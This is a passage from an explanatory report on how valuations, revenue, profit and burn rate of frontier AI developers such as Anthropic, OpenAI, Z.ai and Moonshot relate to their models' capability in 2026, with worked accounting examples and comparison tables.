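Here a is the share's usual return when the market is flat, and b is how strongly it follows the market. On 27 January the S&P 500 fell by about 1.5%. If Nvidia usually moves twice as much as the market and a is close to zero, you would expect it to fall by about 3%. It fell by about 17%, so its abnormal return was about −14%.

The result of an event study depends heavily on which day you choose. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January and Nvidia's shares rose on the next trading day, so a study of the release date would have found that R1 was good for Nvidia.

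*Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023) sorted American listed companies by how much of their employees' work ChatGPT and similar models could do. After ChatGPT's release, shares in the more exposed companies returned about 0.4 percentage points a day more than shares in the less exposed ones. We can infer from this which companies investors expected to gain from using AI, but not whether the developer with the best model gained most.

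Event studies of the developers themselves are only now becoming possible. Oreskovic calls Anthropic the first company to go public whose business is purely frontier models, although MiniMax and Z.ai had already listed in Hong Kong. OpenAI plans to follow in 2027. Even then, share prices will respond to surprises. If investors expect a new Claude to beat every rival by ten points and it wins by five, Anthropic's shares could fall even though the model is the best available.

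### Six companies in mid-2026

The best direct test is to compare valuations and model scores from about the same date for companies that mainly sell models. The valuations for Chinese companies below come from China AI Map's *Valuation*, and the scores are from the Intelligence Index in July.

| Company | Valuation | Basis | Best score | Rank by valuation | Rank by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
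| Anthropic | $965 billion | Funding round, May | 60 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | $840 billion | Funding round, February | 59 | 2 | 2 |
| Z.ai | $64.9 billion | Stock market | 51 | 3 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | $50 billion | Reported talks | 50 or less | 4 | 5 or 6 |
| Moonshot | $20 billion | Funding round | 57 | 5 | 3 |
| MiniMax | $18.7 billion | Stock market | 50 or less | 6 | 5 or 6 |

The squared differences in rank add up to 6 if DeepSeek's best model was ahead of MiniMax's, and to 10 if it was behind:

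ρ = 1 − (6 × 6)/210 = 0.83

ρ = 1 − (6 × 10)/210 = 0.71

Chance alone would produce a correlation this high about 3% of the time in the first case and 7% in the second. DeepSeek's valuation is only a rumour, and without DeepSeek the correlation for the other five is 0.9. So valuation correlated with capability in mid-2026, and more clearly than compute did among the five frontier developers in July.

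Most of the agreement between valuation and score comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which were far ahead in value and slightly ahead in score. Among the four Chinese companies, the correlation is 0.4 or zero. Investors in America and China also differ in how much money they have and what they think of political risks, so part of the gap in value between the American and Chinese companies may have nothing to do with their models.

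The ranks also don't show how poorly the gaps in valuation match the gaps in score. OpenAI was worth 42 times as much as Moonshot, but its best model scored only two points higher.

The clearest mismatch in the table is between Z.ai and Moonshot. Z.ai was worth over three times as much but scored six points lower. The timing is unfair to Moonshot's investors, who agreed on the $20 billion valuation before Kimi K3 came out in July, while Z.ai's valuation came from its current stock market price. China AI Map describes Z.ai as selling to businesses and state-linked organisations, while Moonshot is known for a consumer assistant. Investors may have expected Z.ai's customers to be more profitable even if its models were weaker.

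It would be wrong to add every developer for the sake of a larger sample.

The last widely reported valuation of Mistral, the French developer, was €11.7 billion in a September 2025 funding round, which is too old to compare with scores from July 2026. xAI has had no separate valuation since SpaceX bought it for $250 billion in February 2026.

Rolfes seemed to reach the opposite conclusion in March 2026, writing that valuations are inversely related to quality. But the scores he used rate businesses on factors such as revenue reliability and governance, not on how capable their models are.

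| Company | Valuation | Business quality score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $840 billion | 4.8 |
| Anthropic | $380 billion | 7.4 |
| xAI | $250 billion | 5.4 |
| Databricks | $134 billion | 8.7 |
| Safe Superintelligence | $32 billion | 2.3 |

The rank correlation for all five companies is 0.1, so there is no inverse relationship. It becomes −0.8 only if you leave out Safe Superintelligence. The scoring method also creates some of the inverse pattern, because a fifth of the score depends on revenue relative to capital raised. When OpenAI raised $110 billion, its valuation rose 68% and its score fell 0.4, although nothing about its business had changed except that it had more money.

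### Valuable companies without a model

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 to do research without selling products along the way. In April 2025 it raised $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion, although it had released no model that could be ranked against others. Rolfes still listed its revenue as zero in early 2026. Safe Superintelligence was worth more than Moonshot, which had one of the world's best open-weight models.

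The price makes sense as a bet. Ignoring the discount for time, a 3.2% chance of building a company worth $1 trillion is worth $32 billion, even if the company would otherwise be worth nothing. Investors were presumably judging Sutskever and his colleagues, whose earlier work they knew.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, similarly raised about $2 billion for Thinking Machines Lab in July 2025, at a valuation of $12 billion, before the company had a product.

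Giving such companies a capability score of zero would be a mistake, because a laboratory can have a good model that it hasn't released. Ranking Safe Superintelligence last for capability among the companies in the mid-2026 table lowers the correlation to between 0.61 and 0.71. Leaving it out is more sensible, but the correlation then describes only companies that have released a model.

### The start-ups that dropped out

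Other companies are missing because they stopped competing to build frontier models. 01.AI, founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, was valued at over $1 billion at its peak, but it stopped pretraining them and its core team went to Alibaba. Baichuan, whose last known valuation was $2.8 billion, turned to medical AI.

Leaving out failed companies lowers the correlation between current valuation and model capability, although omitting failures usually makes success look easier than it is. Companies that drop out of the race lose value or stop growing, so they sit near the bottom of both rankings. Adding Baichuan and 01.AI at the bottom of each raises the correlation to between 0.88 and 0.93. This increase is not evidence that money produces good models, since the two companies' valuations are low partly because they quit.

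To find out whether money helps, you would need to start with valuations or funding from before any of the companies failed and see what happened next. S&P Global did roughly this when it revisited 14 generative AI start-ups it had considered front-runners in early 2024. Of the ten best funded, three had since gone bankrupt, lost their staff to a larger company or declined sharply. Nine of the 14 had stalled while newer companies, such as xAI and Perplexity, overtook them.

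OpenAI and Anthropic were the best-funded companies in 2024, and they were still ahead two years later. Early funding predicted the top two places well but the rest poorly. However, S&P Global measured success by growth in valuation, which it calls a crude benchmark. A start-up's valuation could have stalled even as it built better models, or risen because it sold applications that run on other companies' models, as Perplexity largely does.

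### Which came first at Anthropic?

A correlation between valuation and capability can arise because money pays for better models, because better models attract money, or because talented researchers attract both. The dates help to separate these explanations. Rolfes gives the earlier funding rounds:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | Anthropic raises $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion |
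| 12 February 2026 | It raises $30 billion at $380 billion |
| Mid-February | It may have finished training the model behind Claude Fable 5 |
| 28 May | It announces $65 billion of new funding at $965 billion |
| 9 June | Fable 5 takes first place on the Intelligence Index |
| 9 November | It releases Claude Fable 5.2 |
| 19 November | Its shares start trading |

The February date for the end of training comes from Cloutier and colleagues, who estimate that training ended about 114 days before release. If that is roughly right, the $65 billion can't have paid for training Fable 5, and the $30 billion arrived only days before training ended. Anthropic's valuation rose two and a half times between February and May, when the company already had the model and could show investors what it could do. The September round is a more plausible source of the training money, and Anthropic may also have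 spent more freely because it expected to raise more.

Anthropic had also used only about $10 billion, on net, of its investors' money. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion by its October filing and still had $131 billion. Customers' payments must therefore have covered most of its costs, so the size of its valuation can't be what paid for its lead in this period.

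But unspent money can help a company get compute, because a supplier is more willing to build a data centre for a customer that can clearly pay the rent. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed $417 billion of future leases for compute and infrastructure in its filing. Without large reserves, the company would probably have struggled to sign them.

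Since Anthropic usually orders capacity at least a year ahead, most of the money it raised in 2026 will affect models from 2027 onwards. Some of the money may have helped sooner by paying for the short-term compute Anthropic bought in the third quarter, in time for at least part of the work on Fable 5.2.

Research on other industries also suggests that money matters most to companies that have too little of it. The first Global Innovation 1000 study, published by the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton in 2005, compared the thousand companies that spent the most on research and development. It found no clear link between how much they spent and their growth, profits or returns to shareholders. Companies in the bottom tenth for research spending as a share of sales performed worse than their competitors, but those in the top tenth performed no better than theirs. The study measured financial results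 rather than product quality, so it is only a loose parallel to AI models.

Anthropic's listing will be a better test. It raised about $117.6 billion before fees, including the $26 billion from suppliers. By the Llama estimate, if the company used this money to double its training compute and kept its methods the same, its next model would gain just under three ECI points. Shareholders can't force it to do so, because the founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters and an independent trust can appoint most of the directors. Eleven days after the shares began trading, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model.

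## What do revenue, profit and burn rate each measure?

For the first half of 2026, Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, an operating loss of $693 million, an adjusted operating profit of $1.6 billion and a cash inflow from its business of $3.9 billion. All four figures are correct, but they differ in which costs they include and in whether they count money when the company earns or owes it or when it is paid. Readers of the accounts have therefore reached opposite conclusions. Mowshowitz called the company profitable in October, while Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) described profit as "still elusive" a week later.

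### Booked revenue and run-rate revenue

Recognised revenue, also called booked revenue, is the value of what a company delivered to its customers during a period, regardless of when they paid. If a customer pays $1,200 in January for a year's subscription, the company books $100 a month. It records the rest as deferred revenue because it still owes the customer the remaining months of service.

Anthropic made 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 by charging customers for how much they used Claude, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026). Even a large contract of this kind produces no revenue until the customer starts using the model. Anthropic separately discloses firm orders it hasn't yet booked as revenue, together with deferred revenue, as "remaining performance obligations", according to *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations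 and Commitments* (EconoTimes, 2026).

Revenue also depends on both price and the quantity sold. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), so revenue growth understated the growth in customers' use of Claude.

Run-rate revenue takes a recent month or quarter and scales it up to a year. Willison (2026) links to a leaked description of Anthropic's formula:

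run-rate revenue = 13 × usage sales in the last 28 days + 12 × monthly subscription revenue

Using 28 days has the advantage that every period contains the same number of weekends, when businesses presumably use Claude less.

A fast-growing company's run-rate revenue is much higher than the revenue it has booked in any year. The table compares Anthropic's announced or reported run-rates with its accounts.

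| Date | Run-rate revenue | Latest full quarter × 4 | Booked over the latest four full quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | about $9 billion | $8.2 billion | $4.6 billion |
| April 2026 | over $30 billion | $18.9 billion | $8.9 billion |
| May 2026 | over $47 billion | $18.9 billion | $8.9 billion |
| August 2026 | over $65 billion | $46.2 billion | $19.7 billion |

Anthropic's $47 billion run-rate in May was more than five times what it had booked over the previous four full quarters, so it did not represent money the company had already earned. It was still a fair description of current sales, since Anthropic went on to book $11.6 billion for the second quarter, equivalent to $46 billion a year.

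The gap between run-rate and sales over the past twelve months depends on growth. If sales grow by 20% a month, the run-rate, which is twelve times the latest month's sales, is 2.25 times the total for the past twelve months. With no growth, the two are equal. If sales are shrinking, the run-rate is lower.

A run-rate can also mislead if the chosen month was unusually good, as Newsquawk's *Anthropic revenue run rate surpasses USD 65bln ahead of IPO* warns. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* adds that accounting standards don't define the measure, so companies calculate it differently. Some annualise new orders instead of revenue.

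Comparing one company's run-rate with another's booked revenue is even more misleading. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI's revenue was reportedly about $5.7 billion and Anthropic's was $4.7 billion. That was the last full quarter before May 2026, when Anthropic's run-rate was 3.6 times the $13.07 billion OpenAI booked in 2025. Comparing those two figures would make Anthropic look much larger than OpenAI. The two measures also differ within a single company. OpenAI's finance chief gave annualised revenue of over $20 billion for 2025, about one and a half times what the company booked that year.

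### Sales through other companies' clouds

Amazon and Google resell Claude to their cloud customers. If a customer spends $100 on Claude this way and the cloud company keeps part of it, Anthropic could count the full $100 as revenue and the cloud company's share as an expense (gross reporting), or count only what it receives as revenue (net reporting). Under accounting rules, a company reports gross if it controls the service before the customer gets it, and net if it only arranges someone else's sale.

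Suppose the cloud company keeps $20 and running the model costs $40:

| | Gross reporting | Net reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $80 |
| Cost of running the model | $40 | $40 |
| Cloud company's share, as an expense | $20 | |
| Profit | $40 | $40 |
| Profit as a share of revenue | 40% | 50% |
| Gross margin, if the cloud company's share counts as a selling cost | 60% | 50% |

Gross reporting gives the same profit in dollars but 25% more revenue, and so a lower profit margin. It can also give a higher gross margin, depending on where the company records the cloud company's share.

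Anthropic reports these sales gross, according to *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). If a third of its sales went through cloud companies that kept 20%, net reporting would reduce its revenue by about 7%. That would hardly change how its growth looks, but the method matters more in a comparison with OpenAI. Until April 2026, OpenAI received 20% of Microsoft's sales of its models. If OpenAI booked only that share, $100 of customer spending on those models through Microsoft added $20 to its revenue, while $100 spent on Claude through Amazon added $100 to Anthropic's.

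### Gross margin

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after paying for what the company sold:

gross margin = (revenue − cost of serving customers) / revenue

An AI company's main cost of serving customers is inference. Gross margin counts this cost but leaves out model development, advertising and most salaries. It therefore shows whether revenue exceeds the cost of serving customers, but not whether the company can afford its research.

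Estimates of Anthropic's gross margin in the second quarter of 2026 differ. PitchBook estimated about 44% before the IPO filing. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) gave roughly 50%, based on projections Anthropic had shared with investors. Those projections showed the margin rising to 77% by 2028.

In the published accounts, compute and infrastructure, including training, cost 48% of revenue that quarter. Even if Anthropic had used all of its compute to serve customers, it would have had 52% of its revenue left after paying for it. If half of the compute cost went on research, 76% would have been left after paying for the compute that served customers. A margin of 44% is possible only if the cost of serving customers also includes something besides compute, such as the cloud companies' share of sales.

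### Operating profit and the cost of training

The operating result is revenue minus all the costs of running the business, including research. In the breakdown below of Anthropic's operating loss for the first half of 2026, the figures for the main costs are from Franzen, and "other" is the remainder.

| | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.29 |
| Compute and infrastructure | −8.95 |
| Personnel | −3.15 |
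| Sales, marketing and partnerships | −3.17 |
| Other operating costs | −1.71 |
| **Operating result** | **−0.69** |

The half-year total hides a sharp change. Anthropic lost about $1.67 billion in the first quarter and made $974 million in the second.

Operating profit can change quickly because it is a small difference between two large numbers, revenue and operating costs. According to Futurum Group, Anthropic had told investors to expect an operating profit of $559 million on revenue of $10.9 billion for that second quarter. Actual revenue was 6% higher than forecast, and actual operating profit was 74% higher.

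Training costs enter the operating result before the revenue they help produce. A company that builds a factory records it as an asset and spreads the cost over the factory's working life, but a company that trains a model on rented chips generally has to deduct all the rent at once as research spending, even if the model will bring in money for the next two years. The finished model doesn't appear among the company's assets, even though it may be the most valuable thing the company has.

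As a result, a company can report growing losses even when every model pays for itself. Suppose each model earns twice its training cost in the year after training, not counting training itself, and each new model costs three times as much as the last:

| Year | Earned by last year's model | Cost of training the next model | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $1 billion | −$1 billion |
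| 2 | $2 billion | $3 billion | −$1 billion |
| 3 | $6 billion | $9 billion | −$3 billion |
| 4 | $18 billion | $27 billion | −$9 billion |

If the company then keeps its training budget at $27 billion, it makes a profit of $27 billion in the fifth year. But a company whose models never earn back their cost would also report losses, so operating results alone wouldn't distinguish the two companies.

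A developer that buys chips also pays for them before it records most of the cost. If it buys $10 billion of chips that last five years, it spends the $10 billion immediately but records $2 billion a year in operating costs, as depreciation. A competitor that rents the same capacity for $2 billion a year has the same operating costs but spends $2 billion in cash in the first year instead of $10 billion.

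### Why the net loss was so large

The net result includes everything that the operating result leaves out, such as interest, tax and changes in the value of financial contracts. For Anthropic, those changes made up almost all of it:

| First half of 2026 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Operating result | −0.69 |
| Change in value of convertible notes and similar instruments | −72.39 |
| Charge on note purchase agreements | −8.8 |
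| Remaining items | +1.1 |
| **Net result** | **−80.75** |

A convertible note is a loan that the investor can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends $1 billion to a company worth $100 billion and can exchange the loan for 1% of the shares. If the company's value rises to $400 billion, that 1% is worth $4 billion. The company now has to record what it owes as $4 billion, so it reports a loss of $3 billion, although it hasn't paid anyone.

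Anthropic's valuation rose enormously in the first half of 2026, and its recorded debt to noteholders rose with it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows $16.3 Billion First-Half Revenue, $80.7 Billion Loss* (2026) also includes derivative liabilities and SAFEs, in which an investor pays now for shares the company will issue later, in the $72.4 billion. Most of Anthropic's loss therefore came from investors valuing the company more highly. If its valuation had fallen, the same rules would have given it a paper profit.

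The $8.8 billion also comes from revaluing financial contracts, as Parekh explains. The other lines add up to about $1.1 billion more than the net loss, so the remaining items must have added about that much income. This was probably interest, because Anthropic held more than $100 billion for part of the period.

These losses reflect a real cost to the other shareholders, who own less of a valuable company when noteholders get cheap shares. But Anthropic spends no cash on them, and they stop once the notes become shares.

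### From a small loss to a cash inflow

Anthropic's adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion excludes $2.2 billion of shares and similar awards for employees and about $100 million of charitable contributions. The operating loss includes both costs, although neither used cash.

Leaving out share-based pay makes sense for estimating cash, but it understates the cost of running the business. Share awards averaged about $415,000 for each of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees over six months, and without them the company would probably have had to pay higher salaries. Companies also have some freedom in what they adjust for, so their adjusted profits may not be comparable.

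Operating cash flow counts the money that customers, employees and suppliers actually paid or received. Free cash flow then subtracts capital expenditure:

| First half of 2026 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Operating result | −0.69 |
| Share-based pay added back | +2.2 |
| Charitable contributions added back | +0.1 |
| **Adjusted operating result** | **+1.62** |
| Timing of payments and other items | +2.3 |
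| **Operating cash flow** | **+3.93** |
| Capital expenditure | −0.48 |
| **Free cash flow** | **+3.45** |

Anthropic attributed part of the improvement in its cash flow to the timing of payments from customers and to suppliers. If it receives a supplier's bill on 20 June and pays it on 10 July, the cost counts in the first half of the year, but the cash leaves in the second. Prepaid subscriptions have a similar effect, because the company receives the cash before it records the revenue. These differences can reverse in the next period, so the $3.9 billion is a less reliable sign of long-run earning power than it looks.

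### What changed in the third quarter

Anthropic added its unaudited third-quarter results in an amended filing on 2 November. The adjusted results in the table come from the rounded margins it published, which were 19% of revenue in the second quarter and 15% in the third.

| 2026, $ billion | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 | 33.2 |
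| Compute and infrastructure | −3.4 | −5.6 | −9.9 | −18.9 |
| Operating result | −1.7 | +1.0 | −0.6 | −1.3 |
| Adjusted operating result | −0.6 | +2.2 | +2.5 | +4.2 |

The net loss for the nine months was $104 billion, of which Associated Press attributes $94 billion to an accounting adjustment on financing agreements.

In the third quarter, Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million, yet its adjusted profit rose slightly. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company as attributing the operating loss mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term compute and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations to charity.

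Without the donation charge, Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion instead of a loss. The charge has little to do with how well the business is doing, but the expensive compute does, because it used cash and reduced even the adjusted margin. A headline about Anthropic "returning to losses" combines the charge with the compute costs.

### OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai

OpenAI's leaked accounts for 2025 have the same structure. Cape Fear Advisors puts revenue at $13.07 billion, the operating loss at $20.92 billion and the net loss at $60.4 billion. The difference of roughly $40 billion between the two losses came from items below the operating line, which Cape Fear Advisors attributes to revaluing convertible and preferred instruments.

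OpenAI's operating loss was 160% of its revenue in 2025. Augment quotes an operating margin of about −122%, but that is a press-reported figure for the first quarter of 2026, so it can't be combined with 2025 revenue. On that quarter's revenue of $5.7 billion, it implies an operating loss of about $7 billion.

For MiniMax and Z.ai, subtracting the costs in Epoch AI's breakdown from revenue gives a rough operating result:

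| Company and period | Revenue | Operating result | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $27 million | −$285 million | about −1,060% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $53 million | −$261 million | about −490% |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | $1.16 billion | −$2.14 billion | −184% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.07 billion | −$20.92 billion | −160% |
| OpenAI, January–March 2026 | $5.7 billion | −$7.0 billion | −122% |
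| Anthropic, January–March 2026 | $4.73 billion | −$1.67 billion | −35% |
| Anthropic, January–September 2026 | $33.24 billion | −$1.26 billion | −4% |

Z.ai had the worst operating margin but probably a better gross margin than MiniMax. If inference was the only cost of serving customers, Z.ai's gross margin was about 67% and MiniMax's was about 28%. Z.ai's operating margin was worse than MiniMax's because it spent almost seven times its revenue on research compute, while MiniMax spent less than three times its revenue.

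The OpenAI and Anthropic rows for early 2026 are the fairest to compare because they cover the same three months, although OpenAI's figures are unaudited and may follow different accounting choices. OpenAI lost about four times as much as Anthropic on only a fifth more revenue. Comparing OpenAI's net loss for 2025 ($60.4 billion) with Anthropic's for the first half of 2026 ($80.7 billion) would instead make Anthropic look much worse off.

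### Burn rate and runway

Burn rate is the net cash a company uses up per month or year, not counting money from investors or lenders. A common way to calculate it is to take free cash flow and reverse the sign. Runway is how long the company's cash would last at that rate:

runway = cash / burn rate

A company that has $12 billion in the bank and burns $500 million a month has a runway of 24 months if its burn rate stays the same. If the burn rate grows by 5% a month, the money runs out after about 16 months.

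In the first half of 2025, Anthropic's operations used $1.5 billion in cash, or $250 million a month, before capital expenditure. A year later, it had positive free cash flow of about $575 million a month. Its burn rate was then negative, so the runway formula no longer applied.

Anthropic's cash balance grew much faster than that, because investors supplied $110.8 billion in the same six months, according to Parekh. The company would seem hugely profitable from its cash balance alone and close to failing from its net loss alone.

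Burn rate measures how much more cash a company spends than it takes in over a given period. A company that spends $20 billion and takes in $19 billion burns $1 billion, the same as one that spends $1 billion and takes in nothing. Burn rate also differs from losses. A company can report a loss without using any cash, as Anthropic did, and a profitable company can burn cash by buying chips or waiting for customers to pay.

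### Commitments that haven't become costs

In its October filing, Anthropic disclosed about $800 billion of future purchases and leases, almost all for compute. A week later the total was $895.4 billion. These commitments don't count toward its burn rate until Anthropic pays them, and most aren't expenses yet either. If Anthropic signs a contract in 2026 for capacity due in 2029, it hasn't yet used or paid for that capacity.

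The commitments still limit what the company can do later. The $69.8 billion due by the end of September 2027 is about 75% more than Anthropic would spend on compute in a year at its third-quarter rate, so its payments will have to rise sharply even if it makes no further commitments.

Revenue is much less certain, because many customers have no long-term contract. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns that slower demand could put heavy pressure on margins. As a rough calculation, suppose that Anthropic pays the $69.8 billion over a year, has no other compute costs, and keeps its other cash spending at the third-quarter rate of about $18 billion a year. If revenue also stayed at its third-quarter rate of $67.8 billion a year, Anthropic would burn about $20 billion a year, and the $131.7 billion it held in June would last about six and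 a half years. If revenue fell by half, it would burn about $54 billion a year, and the money would last less than two and a half years.

Neither case is a forecast. Anthropic's revenue was still growing, and it has since raised more money, but its payments will also grow as more contracts begin. Still, the calculation shows how a company with a negative burn rate could start burning tens of billions of dollars a year without signing another contract.

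The type of contract affects where payments appear on the cash-flow statement. Under American rules, if a lease works much like buying equipment on credit, the company reports most of each payment as loan repayment, which reduces neither operating cash flow nor free cash flow as companies usually calculate it. One equipment lease alone will cost Anthropic about $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest, according to Franzen. If Anthropic's large leases are of this type, its free cash flow could look healthy while tens of billions of dollars leave the company each year. A sensible estimate of its burn rate would have to include those payments.

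Some contracts are also less binding than their total value suggests. Anthropic's rental deal with SpaceX runs through 2029, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and at $1.25 billion a month, its last three years alone come to $45 billion. But Cape Fear Advisors notes that the contracts carry a 90-day notice period. If Anthropic can use it to leave, its firm obligation at any time is only about $3.75 billion.

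Anthropic may also have to pay more than its published total of $895.4 billion in commitments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments that Anthropic left out of that total.

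## Do revenue, profit or burn rate show how capable a company's models are?

Revenue, profit and burn rate are all unreliable guides to how capable a company's models are. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, although the best Chinese models are only months behind. Anthropic passed OpenAI in revenue in April 2026, the same month OpenAI released the model with the highest ECI score so far. Profit and burn rate are even weaker evidence, because a company can improve both by doing less research. But revenue does affect future models, since companies spend it on compute and use it to convince lenders to finance more.

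### Why Chinese companies earn so little

Epoch AI published the one-tenth figure in October 2026. 张's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？* lists Epoch's estimates for each company, shown here beside July scores on the Intelligence Index.

| Company | Run-rate revenue, around September 2026 | Best score, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion | 60 |
| OpenAI | $40 billion | 59 |
| ByteDance | $4 billion | 50 or less |
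| Alibaba | $2.4 billion | 50 or less |
| Z.ai | $1.8 billion | 51 |
| Moonshot | $1 billion | 57 |
| DeepSeek | $1 billion | 50 or less |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion | 50 or less |

Anthropic earned about 65 times as much as Moonshot with a model that scored three points higher. Among Chinese companies, ByteDance (the owner of TikTok) and Alibaba earned the most, but Moonshot had the best model. The revenue estimates are rough. China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) puts DeepSeek's revenue at only $500 million, using figures from the research firm Rhodium Group.

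Chinese companies have plenty of users. ByteDance's assistant Doubao has about 380 million a month and DeepSeek's has about 130 million. Few users pay, but this is also true of ChatGPT, where about 5% paid in 2025, compared with about 6% for MiniMax's apps. Chinese companies also charge subscribers less. MiniMax's standard video plan costs as little as 55 yuan (about $8) and Z.ai's chatbot subscription about 79 yuan ($12), while ChatGPT Plus costs $20, or roughly twice as much. Consumer prices therefore explain only part of a tenfold gap.

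LeadLeo Research Institute's *Where China’s AI models really make money* describes Chinese vendors that attract customers with free or cheap models and earn money from cloud platforms and project contracts. In 2025, Z.ai got 74% of its revenue from installing models on customers' own systems, mainly for government bodies, state-owned companies and banks. This business is hard to expand because each installation needs its own delivery and maintenance work. By the first half of 2026, Z.ai had cut installations to 13.5% of its revenue and moved towards selling access online.

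Z.ai's run-rate then rose from $74 million in January to $1.6 billion in August, according to 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). The best ECI score from any company rises by about eight points in seven months. Z.ai's models improved too, but the roughly twentyfold increase in revenue reflects how the company sells them more than how much they improved.

Companies also report some of the money their models bring in under other headings. Alibaba's $2.4 billion mostly covers selling access to models, while its "AI-related products" brought in $1.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, equivalent to $7.3 billion a year. ByteDance's video model makes short dramas cheaper to produce, and the producers then buy advertising on ByteDance's platform. Their spending peaked at about 120 million yuan ($18 million) a day, so ByteDance can earn advertising revenue from the model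 without charging much for it.

The clearest reason a good model can earn its developer little is that the developer released it for free. On 26 August 2026, Z.ai published the weights of GLM 5.3 Flash and offered the model at half price on OpenRouter, a marketplace where several companies can sell access to the same model. A day later, 12 other companies were selling the model there. By 15 September there were 26, eight of them cheaper than Z.ai. In 20 days, Z.ai's share of the model's traffic fell from 88% to 22% and its daily volume fell by 70%, while total use of the model rose by 17%.

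张 also reports an estimate that DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models. If that is right, DeepSeek's sales understate the demand for its models by a factor of about 12. Moonshot has tried to collect some of what other companies earn from its models. Its licence for Kimi K3 requires companies that sell access to the model to sign a commercial agreement if their annual revenue is more than $20 million, though it is unclear whether copyright law protects model weights.

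Chinese companies probably also lose revenue because their models are a few months behind. Businesses that pay for a coding agent may want the best one available, so a small lead in capability can produce a large lead in sales. So although revenue greatly exaggerates the capability gap, the table doesn't show that capability is unimportant to customers.

### How Anthropic overtook OpenAI

In February 2026, Epoch AI extrapolated revenue growth of tenfold a year for Anthropic and 3.4-fold for OpenAI. It projected that Anthropic would overtake OpenAI in August, at about $43 billion, with a 90% range from February 2026 to April 2027. Anthropic's growth had already slowed to sevenfold a year since July 2025, which made even August seem optimistic, but the company took the lead in April.

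| Date | Anthropic's run-rate | OpenAI's run-rate | Best models |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | about $9 billion | over $20 billion | OpenAI five points ahead on the ECI |
| April 2026 | over $30 billion | about $24 billion | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro sets an ECI record |
| End of July to August 2026 | $65 billion | over $40 billion | Anthropic one point ahead on the Intelligence Index in July |

The April figure for OpenAI is based on the $2 billion a month that SaaStr's *Anthropic Just Passed OpenAI in Revenue* reports. OpenAI still booked more revenue than Anthropic in the first quarter, but Anthropic almost certainly passed it in the second. Anthropic booked $11.6 billion that quarter, and OpenAI's rate was still only about $10 billion a quarter in August.

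Part of Anthropic's revenue lead over OpenAI comes from accounting, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud companies and OpenAI counts only its own share. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If those companies keep 20% of these sales, counting only Anthropic's share would lower its run-rate by about a tenth, to $27 billion in April and $58.5 billion in August. Anthropic would still be ahead of OpenAI on both dates.

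Overall capability doesn't explain the change well. Anthropic's run-rate went from less than half of OpenAI's to a quarter above it in about four months, and Anthropic didn't release Fable 5, which roughly matched GPT-5.5 Pro, until June.

Coding products fit the timing better. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) suggests that coding agents reached a critical threshold around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Businesses then bought much more from Anthropic. GAI Insights' *Wow. Anthropic Now Expected To Have MORE Revenue Than OpenAI This Year* reports that one in five companies on the payments platform Ramp was paying for Anthropic's products, up from one in 25 a year earlier. According to Tully, the number of businesses paying Anthropic over $100,000 a year rose from 950 in September 2025 to 11,900. Most of them presumably pay by use, and an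 agent that works on a program for hours uses far more tokens than someone asking a chatbot a question.

Sales through cloud marketplaces probably widened Anthropic's lead over OpenAI. Excluding those sales, Anthropic's August run-rate would have been about $33 billion, below OpenAI's. But many of those customers would presumably have bought Claude directly, and Amazon and Google were already reselling it long before 2026, so the marketplaces don't explain why sales rose sharply when they did.

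Coding products are therefore the best explanation, but they depend on how well the model codes. Sales figures can't separate the quality of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from the quality of the model inside it. They do suggest that being very good at one expensive kind of work can bring in more money than scoring slightly higher on average across many tests.

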